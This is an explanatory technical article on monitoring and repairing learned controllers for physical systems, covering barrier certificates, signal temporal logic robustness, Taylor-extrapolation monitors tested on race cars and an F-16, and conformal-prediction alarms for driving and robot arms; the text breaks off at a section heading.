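# Runtime monitoring and repair of learned controllers without certificate functions

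## Learned controllers, monitors, repair and what a certificate would prove

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that engineers train to control a physical system instead of writing its rules by hand. The network takes the system's state as input, such as a car's position and speed, and outputs an action, such as a braking force. Learned controllers can handle tasks that are too irregular for classical control methods, but nobody can tell from a network's weights what it will do in a state that did not occur in training.

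A certificate is a mathematical function used to prove in advance that a controller can never cause harm. Another approach is to monitor the system as it runs and correct the controller when it goes wrong. This requires much less knowledge of the system but usually gives weaker assurance.

### The closed loop and the monitor

Engineers call the physical system the plant. The controller, or policy, reads the plant's state and picks an action, which moves the plant to a new state, and the cycle repeats. Together, the plant and controller form a closed loop. In their survey of the field, *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) write this loop as ẋ = f(x, π(x)), where x is the state, π the controller and f the plant's equations of motion. Because each action affects the next state, errors can build on each other. For example, a slightly wrong steering angle can take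 a car to a position that was rare in training, where the network's next action may be worse.

A trace is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. A safety property specifies a set of unsafe states and requires that no run from a permitted starting state enters that set.

A monitor is a program that reads the states seen so far and either raises an alarm or stays silent. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) defines it as a function from finite sequences of states to a verdict, 0 or 1. A safety violation always shows up in a finite trace, because nothing that happens after a car touches a wall can undo the contact. Stability, however, requires the state to keep getting closer to a goal over unlimited time. A drone that hovers 3 metres from its landing pad after a minute may still converge, and one that hovers a centimetre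 away may drift off, so a monitor that looks only at states cannot tell whether the drone will converge. Engineers can instead set a deadline, such as "within 1 metre of the pad after 60 seconds", which a finite trace can violate.

### Scoring a trace

A verdict of 0 or 1 does not show how close a run came to violating a requirement. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on signals over time, has a numerical score for this, called robustness. STL formulas combine comparisons, such as "gap − 5 > 0", with time operators such as "always" and "eventually". *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025), a software library that builds monitors from STL formulas, scores a comparison by its margin. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the relevant period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

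If the requirement is "the gap always exceeds 5 metres" and readings taken once per second are 12, 9, 6.5, 7 and 10 metres, the margins are 7, 4, 1.5, 2 and 5. The robustness score is the smallest margin, +1.5 metres. If the third reading were 4.2 metres instead, the score would be −0.8, indicating a violation. Conventions differ on a score of exactly zero. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats it as inconclusive, while Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, count it as satisfied. Because the score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, a car whose gap falls to 4.2 metres for one second gets the same −0.8 as a car whose gap stays there for forty seconds.

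During operation the trace is unfinished, so it does not yet have a single score. Deshmukh and colleagues compute an interval that contains every score the finished trace could still get. If the first three readings are 12, 9 and 6.5, the final score can be no higher than +1.5, and it could fall to −5 if the gap closes completely, so the interval runs from −5 to +1.5. If the third reading were 4.2 instead, the upper end would be −0.8 and a violation would be certain. Deshmukh and colleagues used this to abort simulations as soon as the outcome was settled. In most of their experiments, this saved 10 to 20 per cent of the simulation time, with an overhead below 1 per cent.

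### The last useful alarm

Certainty about a violation can come too late to be useful. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall, travels towards it at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 25 metres to stop, because braking takes 20/8 = 2.5 seconds at an average speed of 10 m/s. (In general the stopping distance is v²/2a, for speed v and braking rate a.) Now suppose the controller never brakes.

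| Time | Gap to the wall | Gap minus stopping distance | Score so far for "gap always exceeds 5 m" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 5 m | +25 |
| 0.25 s | 25 m | 0 m | +20 |
| 1.25 s | 5 m | −20 m | 0 |
| 1.5 s | 0 m | −25 m | −5 |

A monitor that checks only for contact raises its alarm at 1.5 seconds, the moment of impact. To prevent the collision, the car must start braking by 0.25 seconds. Monitoring the 5-metre gap instead helps very little, because that alarm comes at 1.25 seconds, and a car that brakes hard from then still hits the wall at about 18 m/s. The robustness score at 0.25 seconds is +20, well above zero, even though the collision is about to become unavoidable.

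Yu and colleagues use the same example of a car heading for a wall to explain that a simple monitor misses states that don't yet break a rule but inevitably lead to a violation. Equipment delays leave even less time to react. If the monitor reads the state every 0.1 seconds, its last reading before the deadline comes at 0.2 seconds, which leaves 0.05 seconds to compute a verdict and apply the brakes.

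A useful monitor therefore has to predict, and the accuracy of its predictions depends on its model of the plant. Here the model is a single number, the braking rate. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 6 m/s², it needs 33 metres to stop and cannot stop in time even if it brakes immediately. A monitor that still assumes 8 m/s² would calculate that the car has 5 metres to spare.

### What a barrier certificate proves

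The third column of the table, the gap minus the stopping distance, is an example of a barrier function. Such a function B assigns a number to every state and is meant to be non-negative on a safe region and negative on the unsafe states. It becomes a certificate once somebody proves three conditions, which Yu and colleagues state as follows:

- **Initial condition:** B ≥ 0 at every state in which a run may start.
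- **Safety condition:** B < 0 at every unsafe state.
- **Non-decreasing condition:** wherever B ≥ 0, the rate of change of B along the closed loop's motion, plus B itself, is at least zero.

The name "non-decreasing condition" is a little loose, because the condition lets B fall at a rate (per second) no greater than its current value. When B = 0, the condition does not let B fall.

Together these conditions imply safety. Every run starts with B at or above zero, and B is negative at every unsafe state. Since B changes continuously, a run could reach an unsafe state only if B fell through zero. The non-decreasing condition rules this out because, if dB/dt ≥ −B, then after t seconds B is still at least its starting value times e^(−t), which shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative. The run therefore stays in the region where B ≥ 0 for as long as it lasts. *Efficient Verification and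 Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives the same argument in terms of sets, where the region contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, and no run leaves it. Because the argument doesn't require following any particular run, it covers infinitely many runs over unlimited time.

For the car, B = d − v²/16, where d is the gap and v the speed. Positions beyond the wall have negative d and hence negative B. At the start B is 5. Under full braking the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so B stays at 5 until the car stands still, 5 metres from the wall. All the conditions hold. A controller that keeps the speed at 20 m/s makes B fall by 20 per second where the condition allows only 5, so the same function certifies the braking controller and fails for the other one. A barrier certificate is thus a statement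 about a closed loop, and a change of controller calls for a new proof. (Readers who go to the literature should check the signs: Dawson and colleagues use the reverse convention, with the safe region at or below zero.)

### Why the proof is hard to get

The formula for B is easy to write down for a car and a wall but not for a drone among other drones, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as B. Yu and colleagues explain that the training penalises this network at each sampled state where a condition fails. This pushes the network towards a valid certificate but doesn't guarantee one, because the conditions must also hold at all the states between the samples.

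Checking those states normally requires the plant's equations, because the non-decreasing condition contains the rate of change of B, which depends on how the plant responds to the controller's action. One can estimate that rate from two successive observations, but only at states the system has visited. Yu and colleagues conclude that when the plant's equations are unknown, nobody can guarantee that the certificate holds at every state without further assumptions.

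Even with known equations, the computation needed for a proof grows steeply with the number of state variables. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) illustrates this with a simple grid. Checking a condition to precision c, when the functions involved have slope at most L, requires grid points about c/L apart. A state space with d dimensions and sides of length one then needs about (L/c)^d points. If L/c is 100, that makes 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six, the number of dimensions needed to describe position and velocity in space. A grid along a single trace needs about 100 points in either case. Most of the work in a full proof goes into states that no actual run will visit, which is the best argument for monitoring.

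Better algorithms than a grid exist, but they only reduce the problem. Ren and colleagues examine only the pieces of the network that meet the boundary B = 0. Even so, a 20-neuron certificate for a six-dimensional system took them about 5,000 times as long to verify as a 32-neuron certificate for a two-dimensional one. The two systems also have different equations, so dimension does not explain the whole difference. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) identify verification as the main computational bottleneck and attribute it to the size of the network and the dimension of the plant. They replaced exact reasoning with linear upper and lower bounds, which cut one proof from 635 seconds to under 2. Their slowest case still took 36 minutes and required checks on three million regions.

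Two results show that special structure can relax these limits. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (Wooding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) bases its proof on one recorded trajectory instead of the full equations. The recording must be free of noise, and the user must supply a list of mathematical terms that includes every term in the true equations. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) requires only a simulator and certifies a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. Its method applies to monotone systems, in which raising any state variable or input never lowers the next state. Traffic networks are a common example, because more cars now do not lead to fewer cars later. The unsafe set must follow the same ordering, so any state larger than an unsafe one must also be unsafe. A closed loop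 that contains a neural network may not preserve this ordering if the network was trained without regard to it.

### Four strengths of assurance

A proof for all states is the strongest assurance available, but it holds only as far as the equations it relies on are correct. When engineers can't obtain such a proof, they can accept a weaker assurance.

A proof over a short horizon covers only the next few moments of the current run. Suppose the car in the example can accelerate at no more than 3 m/s². Whatever the network does, the car will travel at most 21.5 metres in the next second, so it cannot reach the wall in that time. This proof requires no certificate and no access to the network, but it covers only that second, after which the car may be 8.5 metres from the wall, moving at 23 m/s and unable to stop in time. The horizon therefore has to be at least as long as it takes to bring the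 system to safety. Henzinger and colleagues, who check a certificate over such a horizon during operation, give the time needed to stop a vehicle as an example. They concede that a fail-safe may still react too late if the system is already close to the edge of the safe region.

A probability bound is based on a sample of runs. After 300 independent runs without a violation, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a violation is below 1 per cent per run. If the chance were 1 per cent or more, such a series would occur less than 5 per cent of the time. Wooding and colleagues describe one such method, the scenario approach, whose probabilistic guarantees grow stronger with more data. These bounds assume that future runs resemble the sampled ones, so 300 runs on dry roads do not bound the risk on ice.

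The weakest assurance is a measured safety rate, which describes only the test runs it was calculated from. It can mean the share of runs that stay safe or the share of time spent safe, and the two can give very different numbers. If a simulated drone enters the unsafe set in only one of ten 100-second runs and spends 6 seconds there, the safety rate is 90 per cent by runs and 99.4 per cent by time. Yu and colleagues report the share of time, which is the more flattering measure for collisions because a brief crash in a long simulation barely affects it.

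### Three operations called repair

Once a monitor finds a problem, someone or something has to correct it, and researchers use "repair" for several different operations.

Action repair replaces one unsafe action during operation and leaves the network unchanged. Dawson and colleagues describe a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the action closest to the controller's output among those that satisfy the barrier function condition. In the car example, the network's first output is to hold speed, and the mildest action that satisfies the non-decreasing condition is to brake at 6 m/s². Handing control to a backup controller is less precise and might mean full braking at once. In both cases, the network will output the same bad action the next time the same state occurs.

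Trace repair starts from a recording of a bad run and searches for actions that would have made the run safe. For the car, one such repair is full braking from 0.25 seconds onwards. Finding it requires a model or a simulator, because the changed actions lead to states that are not in the recording. Engineers can then use the repaired run as training data.

Network repair changes the controller's weights to stop its unsafe behaviour. In the method of Yu and colleagues, the monitor checks runs from a sample of starting states and collects the states at which it raises an alarm. The training algorithm then retrains the network on those states, and the cycle repeats until the monitor finds no further violations. Because the same weights determine the action in every state, fixing one fault can introduce another elsewhere. Yu and colleagues give no guarantee for the repaired controller and say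 it could in principle perform worse than the original, although they never saw this in their experiments.

Much of the work called "repair" therefore happens between runs, even when a paper's title mentions runtime. The monitor may operate while the system is moving, but retraining begins after the run and can only benefit later runs. Action repair could have kept the car from hitting the wall, whereas trace repair and network repair would have started from the recording of the crash.

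## Predicting a violation from recent states: race cars and a fighter jet

In the strictest black-box setting, a monitor has no equations for the plant or the controller and no plant parameters, such as a car's braking rate. It receives only the state at regular intervals. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, predict violations in this setting by extending the system's recent motion a short way into the future.

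The Taylor-based predictive monitor (TPM) needs a safety function φ, which gives every state a score, negative if the state is unsafe. For a race car, φ can be the distance to the edge of the track minus a required margin. The engineer must therefore know where the edges are, but not how the car responds to steering.

### Extending the recent motion

Let x₀ be the newest reading, x₋₁ and x₋₂ the two before it, and τ the time between readings. The monitor estimates the current rate of change and acceleration from backward differences:

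- D₁ = (x₀ − x₋₁)/τ
- D₂ = (x₀ − 2x₋₁ + x₋₂)/τ²

The general formula is Dᵢ = Σ (−1)ʲ C(i, j) x₋ⱼ / τⁱ, where j runs from 0 to i and C(i, j) is the binomial coefficient. The monitor then puts these estimates into a Taylor polynomial, which approximates a smooth function near a point from its derivatives there. The predicted state T seconds ahead is

P(T) = x₀ + D₁T + D₂T²/2 + … + DₗTˡ/l!

A polynomial of degree l requires the latest l + 1 readings. The formula applies to each state variable. The monitor evaluates P at the next h sampling times, computes φ at each predicted state and outputs the scores, their minimum or the first time φ drops below zero. When a new reading arrives, the monitor drops the oldest one and repeats the calculation.

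Suppose a car's distance to a wall, measured every 0.1 seconds, is 10.16, 9.04 and then 8.00 metres. The latest difference gives a speed of 10.4 m/s towards the wall. At that speed the car covers the remaining 8 metres in about 0.77 seconds. This is the time-to-collision (TTC) method, a common warning measure in research on self-driving cars. It corresponds to a polynomial of degree 1.

The three readings also show that the car is slowing down. The second difference is (8.00 − 18.08 + 10.16)/0.01 = 8 m/s², so the degree-2 forecast is 8 − 10.4T + 4T². The forecast reaches its minimum of 1.24 metres at T = 1.3 seconds, so the monitor raises no alarm if the only requirement is to avoid contact.

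The car is actually braking at a steady 8 m/s² and stops 1.75 metres from the wall. The forecast puts it half a metre too close because it uses 10.4 m/s, the average speed over the last tenth of a second, instead of the current speed of 10.0 m/s. A parabola drawn exactly through the three readings would give the correct answer. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues correctly remark that every way of passing a degree-l polynomial through l + 1 points gives the same result, but the polynomial from their formula misses the two older readings by 4 and 8 centimetres. They leave more accurate difference formulas to future work. At the race car's sampling interval of 0.01 seconds, the flaw shifts a half-second forecast by only 2 centimetres for the same braking.

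### Why the error grows with the horizon

The theorem that bounds the prediction error assumes that the trajectory is smooth, meaning that its first l + 1 derivatives exist and are continuous. It also needs an upper limit Bₚ on the size of each derivative p. For degree 2, the leading terms of the bound are

B₃T³/6 + τ(B₂T/2 + B₃T²/2)

The term B₃T³/6 covers what the parabola leaves out, namely changes in the acceleration. The part multiplied by τ covers the error of estimating speed and acceleration from differences. (The printed theorem omits the powers of T in that part. For the braking car it would allow an error of 0.40 metres at any horizon, but the real error when the car stops, 1.25 seconds after the last reading, is 0.50 metres. With the powers restored, the bound gives exactly 0.50.)

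The T³ term limits the prediction horizon. If the acceleration can change by 10 m/s² per second, the error from the term B₃T³/6 can reach 0.2 metres after half a second, 1.7 metres after one second and 13 metres after two. Faster sampling shrinks only the part of the error multiplied by τ. A higher degree replaces T³ with a higher power of T, which reduces the error over short horizons, but it relies on derivatives that are harder to estimate and often larger.

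In a black-box setting, nobody knows the limits Bₚ either, unless they follow from physical facts such as the maximum braking force. Without these limits, the monitor still produces a forecast, but with no guarantee.

### Seventy race-car controllers, none of them learned

Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues compared TPM with time-to-collision in two simulations. In one, a 1:10-scale race car had to stay more than 0.5 metres from the edges of its track, with a reading every 0.01 seconds. They ran 70 controllers for a total of about 3.4 million steps, or nine and a half hours of driving.

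All 70 controllers were hand-written rules, not neural networks. They came from a thesis by Kresse (2024), *Deep Off-Policy Evaluation with Autonomous Racing Cars*, which varied the parameters of two families of rules. The 54 Pure Pursuit controllers steer along an arc towards a point a little way ahead on a precomputed racing line. The 16 Follow-the-Gap controllers use a laser scanner to find directions in which the track is clear and steer towards the middle of the largest opening. Kresse chose hand-written rules because networks trained in a simulator can fail on a real car.

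The other simulation was of an F-16 fighter jet, which has 16 state variables and must stay between 1,000 and 45,000 feet. The monitor read the state every 0.033 seconds, for 33.75 million steps. The simulated aircraft comes from a benchmark by Heidlauf, Collins and colleagues (2018), *Verification Challenges in F-16 Ground Collision Avoidance and Other Automated Maneuvers*. Its controllers are not learned either. They combine linear-quadratic regulators, a classical design computed from a simplified model of the aircraft, with a state machine that selects the manoeuvre.

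The formula does not include the controller, so the monitor would run unchanged with a neural network controller. But its accuracy depends on how smoothly the plant moves under the controller, and these experiments cannot show how smooth that motion would be with a learned one.

| Simulation | Horizon | Detection rate, TPM | Detection rate, TTC | False-alarm rate, TPM | False-alarm rate, TTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
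| Race car, Pure Pursuit | 0.5 s | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Race car, Pure Pursuit | 1 s | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Race car, Follow-the-Gap | 0.5 s | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Race car, Follow-the-Gap | 1 s | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |
| F-16 | 1.65 s | 100% | 100% | 0.07% | 1.0% |

The rates are calculated over time steps, not runs. The number of steps that required a warning is the same at both horizons (99,034 for Follow-the-Gap), so the detection rate is apparently the share of unsafe steps that were preceded by a warning. A long stay near the edge would therefore count more than a brief one. The false-alarm rate is the share of the remaining steps with a wrong warning.

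With Pure Pursuit, TPM is better on both measures. Time-to-collision extends the motion in a straight line, which works badly on a track with bends. After half a second, a car going round a bend of 2-metre radius at 3 m/s is about 0.55 metres from the straight-line forecast, which is more than the safety margin. A forecast that includes the acceleration towards the inside of the bend is off by about 0.14 metres.

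With Follow-the-Gap, TPM misses far fewer violations but raises more false alarms. At a one-second horizon, 64 per cent of its warnings are false, and a car would spend nearly 14 seconds of every minute under a false warning. That is far too much if each warning made the car brake. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues attribute the false alarms to less smooth trajectories. The trajectories are probably less smooth because the steering rule's target direction can jump when a different gap becomes the largest.

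The F-16 figures deserve less weight. The published true-negative rates are 0.989 for TPM and 0.86 for time-to-collision, but the published counts give about 0.999 and 0.990. The table above uses the counts, which also appear inconsistent. Neither method missed a violation, so their numbers of correct warnings should match if both monitors ran on the same flights, but they differ by 187,000. TPM also predicted the smallest safety distance within the horizon more accurately, with an error of 72 feet against 109.

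A comparison of polynomial degrees is consistent with the error bound. Degree 2 was best for predicting the race car's position, degree 3 was best for the F-16's state, and higher degrees did worse. With Follow-the-Gap, degree 1 was slightly better than degree 2 for predictions more than 0.8 seconds ahead.

Computing time is not an obstacle. On a desktop computer, a Python version took less than 1 millisecond per reading for short horizons and about 2 milliseconds for longer ones. The longer time is a fifth of the race car's sampling interval.

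Whether the warnings come early enough depends on the vehicle. With the half-second horizon, TPM's first warning for Follow-the-Gap came on average 0.47 seconds before the car became unsafe, compared with 0.39 for time-to-collision. At 5 m/s, the top speed in Kresse's thesis, a car covers 2.4 metres in 0.47 seconds and can stop within that distance if it brakes at 5.3 m/s². The full-size car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s, but a half-second horizon would give only 10 metres of warning.

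### A millimetre of sensor noise

Sensor noise is the method's most serious weakness, and neither experiment's description mentions it. If every position reading can be wrong by 1 millimetre in either direction, the error in the second difference can reach 4 millimetres, because it adds the newest and oldest readings and subtracts the middle one twice. Dividing by τ² = 0.0001 gives an acceleration error of 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity. An error that large makes the predicted position half a second ahead wrong by about 5 metres.

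These are the largest possible errors, but typical ones are not much smaller. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, the half-second forecast has a standard deviation of 3.1 metres, on a track where the safety margin is 0.5 metres. Time-to-collision uses only the first difference, so the same errors can shift its forecast by at most about 10 centimetres. A small amount of noise is enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods.

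Higher-degree polynomials amplify measurement errors even more. With degree 3, the best choice for the F-16, an error of 0.001 feet in each altitude reading can shift a 50-step forecast by about 170 feet.

A shorter sampling interval is better under the theorem but worse when the readings are noisy. Sampling ten times faster divides the differencing error by ten but multiplies the effect of noise on the acceleration by a hundred. If the monitor used only every tenth reading of the race car, the same one-millimetre error would shift the half-second forecast by about 5 centimetres instead of 5 metres.

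Numerical analysts have long known about this problem. Komarov, van Breugel and Kutz (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Numerical Differentiation Methods*, call finite differences, the family that includes the monitor's formula, "one of the worst choices for real data". *Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019), a study on recovering the laws of motion from measured heights of falling objects, reports that differentiating the heights twice would create an "intolerable noise level". The study used a Savitzky-Golay filter to reduce the noise. This filter fits a low-degree polynomial to neighbouring readings and replaces each reading with the fitted value.

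Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues mention a similar remedy, fitting a polynomial to more than l + 1 readings, but leave it and the study of "numerical instabilities" to future work. A parabola fitted by least squares to the last 21 readings, which span 0.2 seconds, reduces the standard deviation of the half-second forecast from 3.1 metres to 2.4 centimetres. But the forecast responds more slowly when the car's motion changes, because the fit still includes readings from before the change.

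A monitor cannot use many of the best methods for noisy data because they smooth each reading using later ones. A Kalman filter can run during operation. It combines each new reading with a prediction from a model of the motion, weighting the two by their uncertainty. Komarov and colleagues demonstrate one on a simulated car with cruise control, using noisy position readings taken every 0.01 seconds. The filter recovers the motion accurately, although its estimate jumps with new readings, especially at the start. But its equations include the car's friction, the slope of the road and the cruise controller's settings, which are all unknown in a black-box setting.

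A cruder model may be enough. When both the system and the noise are unknown, *Numerical differentiation of noisy data* (2020) uses a Kalman smoother that treats the acceleration as constant. The full smoother also passes backwards over the data, but the forward pass needs no future readings, so it could run inside a monitor. An engineer would still have to tune it to balance noise against delay, as when choosing the length of a fitting window.

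### When the controller changes its action

Smoothing does not help when the controller changes its behaviour. Suppose the car 8 metres from the wall releases its brake just after the third reading. It now travels at a constant 10 m/s and will hit the wall in 0.8 seconds. TPM raises no alarm because it has just forecast a stop 1.2 metres short of the wall. The cruder time-to-collision forecast of 0.77 seconds is almost exactly right.

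The next reading, 7.00 metres, corrects the forecast, which now shows a crash in 0.84 seconds. At 10 m/s the car needs 6.25 metres to stop, so it must start braking within 0.075 seconds. With a horizon of only half a second, the monitor would not have raised an alarm yet. A longer fitting window would also delay the correction, since most of its readings would come from when the car was braking.

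An extrapolation therefore assumes that the controller will keep behaving much as it has. The F-16 benchmark of Heidlauf and colleagues includes a manoeuvre that breaks this assumption by design. To avoid the ground, the aircraft first rolls until its wings are level and then pulls up at 5 g. During the roll, the recent altitudes give no sign of the pull-up, so a monitor may predict a crash that the controller is about to prevent. The aircraft's equations are also not smooth, because they can use look-up tables from wind-tunnel measurements and the engine behaves differently above 70 per cent throttle, where the afterburner starts. The monitor can still run on such a system, but the error theorem does not cover it.

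A neural network can cause the same difficulty if small changes in the state lead to large changes in its action. An engineer with access to the network could compute its next action instead of assuming that the current action continues, but would then need a model of the plant to predict that action's effect.

### Forecasts that use more information

Other predictive monitors rely on more knowledge of the system. *Predictive Varanus* (2026) checks a stream of events against a formal model of what the system can do. In its main test, the events came from a simulated rover mission. If no continuation allowed by the model can satisfy a requirement, the monitor reports the violation before it happens. It deduces the violation from the model instead of extrapolating, so its predictions are only as reliable as the model. Checking took only 1.84 milliseconds per event.

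Another approach estimates the probability of a violation instead of predicting a single path. *Predictive Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, a presentation on monitoring drones, describes a method that extrapolates a vehicle model under uncertain wind and GPS error to compute the probability of reaching an unsafe set. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026), which is about monitoring advanced AI systems, defines a predictive monitor as a program that estimates the probability of a bad pattern within the next k steps, and suggests sampling as one way to build it. Sampling works for software that can be run forward many times from the same point, but it requires a simulator for a car on the road, which can't be rerun.

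All these forecasts of physical motion end at some horizon. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the limitation of predictive monitoring, including TPM, and monitors a certificate instead. There is little room to extend TPM's horizon for the race car. With Follow-the-Gap, increasing it from half a second to one second raised the detection rate by less than half a percentage point and made false alarms nearly five times as frequent.

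## Alarms calibrated on recorded runs: from flight simulation to robot arms

The error theorem for Taylor extrapolation requires bounds on the motion's derivatives, which are unknown in a black-box setting. Engineers can instead measure a predictor's errors on recorded runs and use them to set a safety margin. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing that margin. It works with any predictor, including a neural network, and requires no equations for the plant or the controller.

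### From past errors to a margin

Suppose a car must keep a gap of more than 5 metres. Partway through a run, a predictor forecasts the robustness score that the finished run will have, which is the smallest gap minus 5 metres. The engineer picks an acceptable error rate δ, say 0.05, and then works through four steps:

1. Hold out n recorded runs that played no part in training the predictor. These are the calibration runs.
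2. Cut each recording at the moment when the monitor would have to decide, let the predictor forecast the rest, and subtract the actual score from the forecast score. A positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This error is the margin C.
4. During operation, raise an alarm unless the forecast score is above C.

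With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95. Suppose the 95th smallest error is 1.8 metres. The monitor then raises no alarm at a forecast score of 2.5 metres, but it does raise one at 1.2 metres, even though a true score of 1.2 metres would satisfy the requirement.

The proof is a counting argument about where the new run's error ranks among the 99 old ones. If all 100 runs come independently from the same distribution, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so with a probability of 95 per cent it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error. The proof also works if the runs are merely exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. It holds even for a poor predictor, but the margin will then be large and there will be many false alarms.

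The formula also sets a minimum number of runs. With 18 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the rank is 19, which exceeds the number of runs, so no finite margin gives the guarantee. With 19 runs, the margin is the largest error in the set.

### What the 95 per cent refers to

The guarantee is an average over new runs and over possible sets of calibration runs. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) stress in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that it does not apply to any particular calibration set on its own. With 99 calibration runs, about one set in forty yields a margin that covers fewer than 90 per cent of future runs. With several thousand, coverage stays within about a percentage point of the target.

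The guarantee does not hold for a particular state or run either. If 95 per cent of runs are on dry roads and 5 per cent on ice, a margin can be right on every dry run, wrong on every icy one, and still meet the target.

The theorem also bounds missed violations as a share of all runs, not of the runs that end in a violation. The monitor can miss a violation only if the forecast was too optimistic by at least C, which happens in at most 5 per cent of runs. But if only 2 per cent of runs violate the requirement, a monitor that never raises an alarm meets the same bound. An engineer therefore has to set δ well below the violation rate, and a δ of 0.001 requires at least 999 calibration runs. The theorem does not limit false alarms.

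### A fighter jet and two learned drivers

Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues had earlier combined neural networks with conformal prediction in neural predictive monitoring. They train a network to predict from the current state whether the system can reach an unsafe state within the horizon. Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti (2021), in *Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, extend this to systems whose full state cannot be observed. They also use conformal prediction to identify unreliable predictions, and retrain the monitor on the inputs that produced them. According to *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023), this check takes hardly more computation than running the network itself.

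A network trained for one requirement needs retraining when that requirement changes. Lindemann and colleagues avoid this by forecasting future states with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, and computing the STL robustness score from the forecast. A new requirement then needs only a new margin.

Their first test used the simulated F-16 of Heidlauf and colleagues as it manoeuvred to avoid hitting the ground. They trained the LSTM on 1,520 flights, calibrated it on 5,680 and tested it on 100. At 2.3 seconds into each flight, the monitor predicted whether the aircraft would stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. As in the TPM experiments, the controller was conventional.

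The second test did involve learned controllers. Two neural networks steered a car through a long left turn in CARLA, a driving simulator, with random noise added to their commands. One network had learned by imitating an expert, and the other used a barrier function learned from expert demonstrations. For each network, Lindemann and colleagues recorded 1,000 runs and used 700 for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing. One requirement was that the car stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre after the first ten seconds. The other was that a car more than 1.25 metres off centre return inside that distance within five seconds and stay there for another five.

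| Controller | Requirement | Error within the margin | No missed violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16, conventional | Stay above 750 m | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Car, imitation | Stay within 2.25 m | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Car, imitation | Return to the centre | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Car, learned barrier | Stay within 2.25 m | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Car, learned barrier | Return to the centre | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

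The target was 95 per cent in every row. The 92 is consistent with the theorem, because a margin with exactly 95 per cent coverage would score 92 or lower in about one in eight tests of 100 runs. The last column counts every run with an alarm as a success, even if the alarm was unjustified, so a monitor that always raised the alarm would score 100.

Each margin also applies to only one decision time. A monitor that decides at every step needs a margin for each step, and its chance of at least one error during a run can exceed δ.

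Lindemann and colleagues also tested an indirect version, which puts a margin around every forecast state and then computes the worst score within those margins. This shows the engineer which part of a requirement is in danger and when. The indirect version needs far more data because the error rate must be divided among all the forecast steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.00025 per step, which takes at least 3,999 calibration runs. Even with 5,680 runs, the formula selects the error ranked 5,680th, so the margin at every step is the largest error in the set. Each car controller had only 200 calibration runs, too few for the indirect version.

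### Robots that act on camera images

An STL requirement can be written only if someone can specify what counts as a violation. Nobody can list all the camera images that would show a towel badly folded by a robot arm. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, therefore separates monitors that check a logical specification from those that define an error indirectly, for example through labelled failures, unfamiliar states or the judgement of a model that interprets images. A failure in this work usually means the robot doesn't complete its task, which may or may not be dangerous.

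Most of these robots learn by imitating human demonstrations. At each decision, the network generates a short sequence of future actions, called an action chunk. The robot carries out the first few actions, then the network generates a new chunk. Generation is partly random, so the same image can lead to different chunks.

The monitor reads a signal that tends to rise when the robot is in trouble. Because engineers can rarely collect examples of every kind of failure, they calibrate the alarm threshold on successful runs. The resulting guarantee limits false alarms to at most a share δ of successful runs under the same conditions, but it does not limit missed failures.

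The threshold usually varies over time, since a signal that is normal during a difficult grasp may be alarming when the arm is only moving. Functional conformal prediction sets the threshold at each moment by adding a width to the average signal of the successful runs. It chooses the width so that, with probability 1 − δ, the signal of a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout the run.

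*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents such a detector, FAIL-Detect, and compares several signals. The best signal comes from a network that learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a known distribution. An unfamiliar observation produces unusually large noise. The paper reports an average balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent on four simulated tasks and 74 per cent on two tasks with a real robot. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs that trigger no alarm, so guessing scores 50 per cent. These averages use the best signal in each test, which an engineer would not know in advance.

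### FIPER: unfamiliar images and undecided actions

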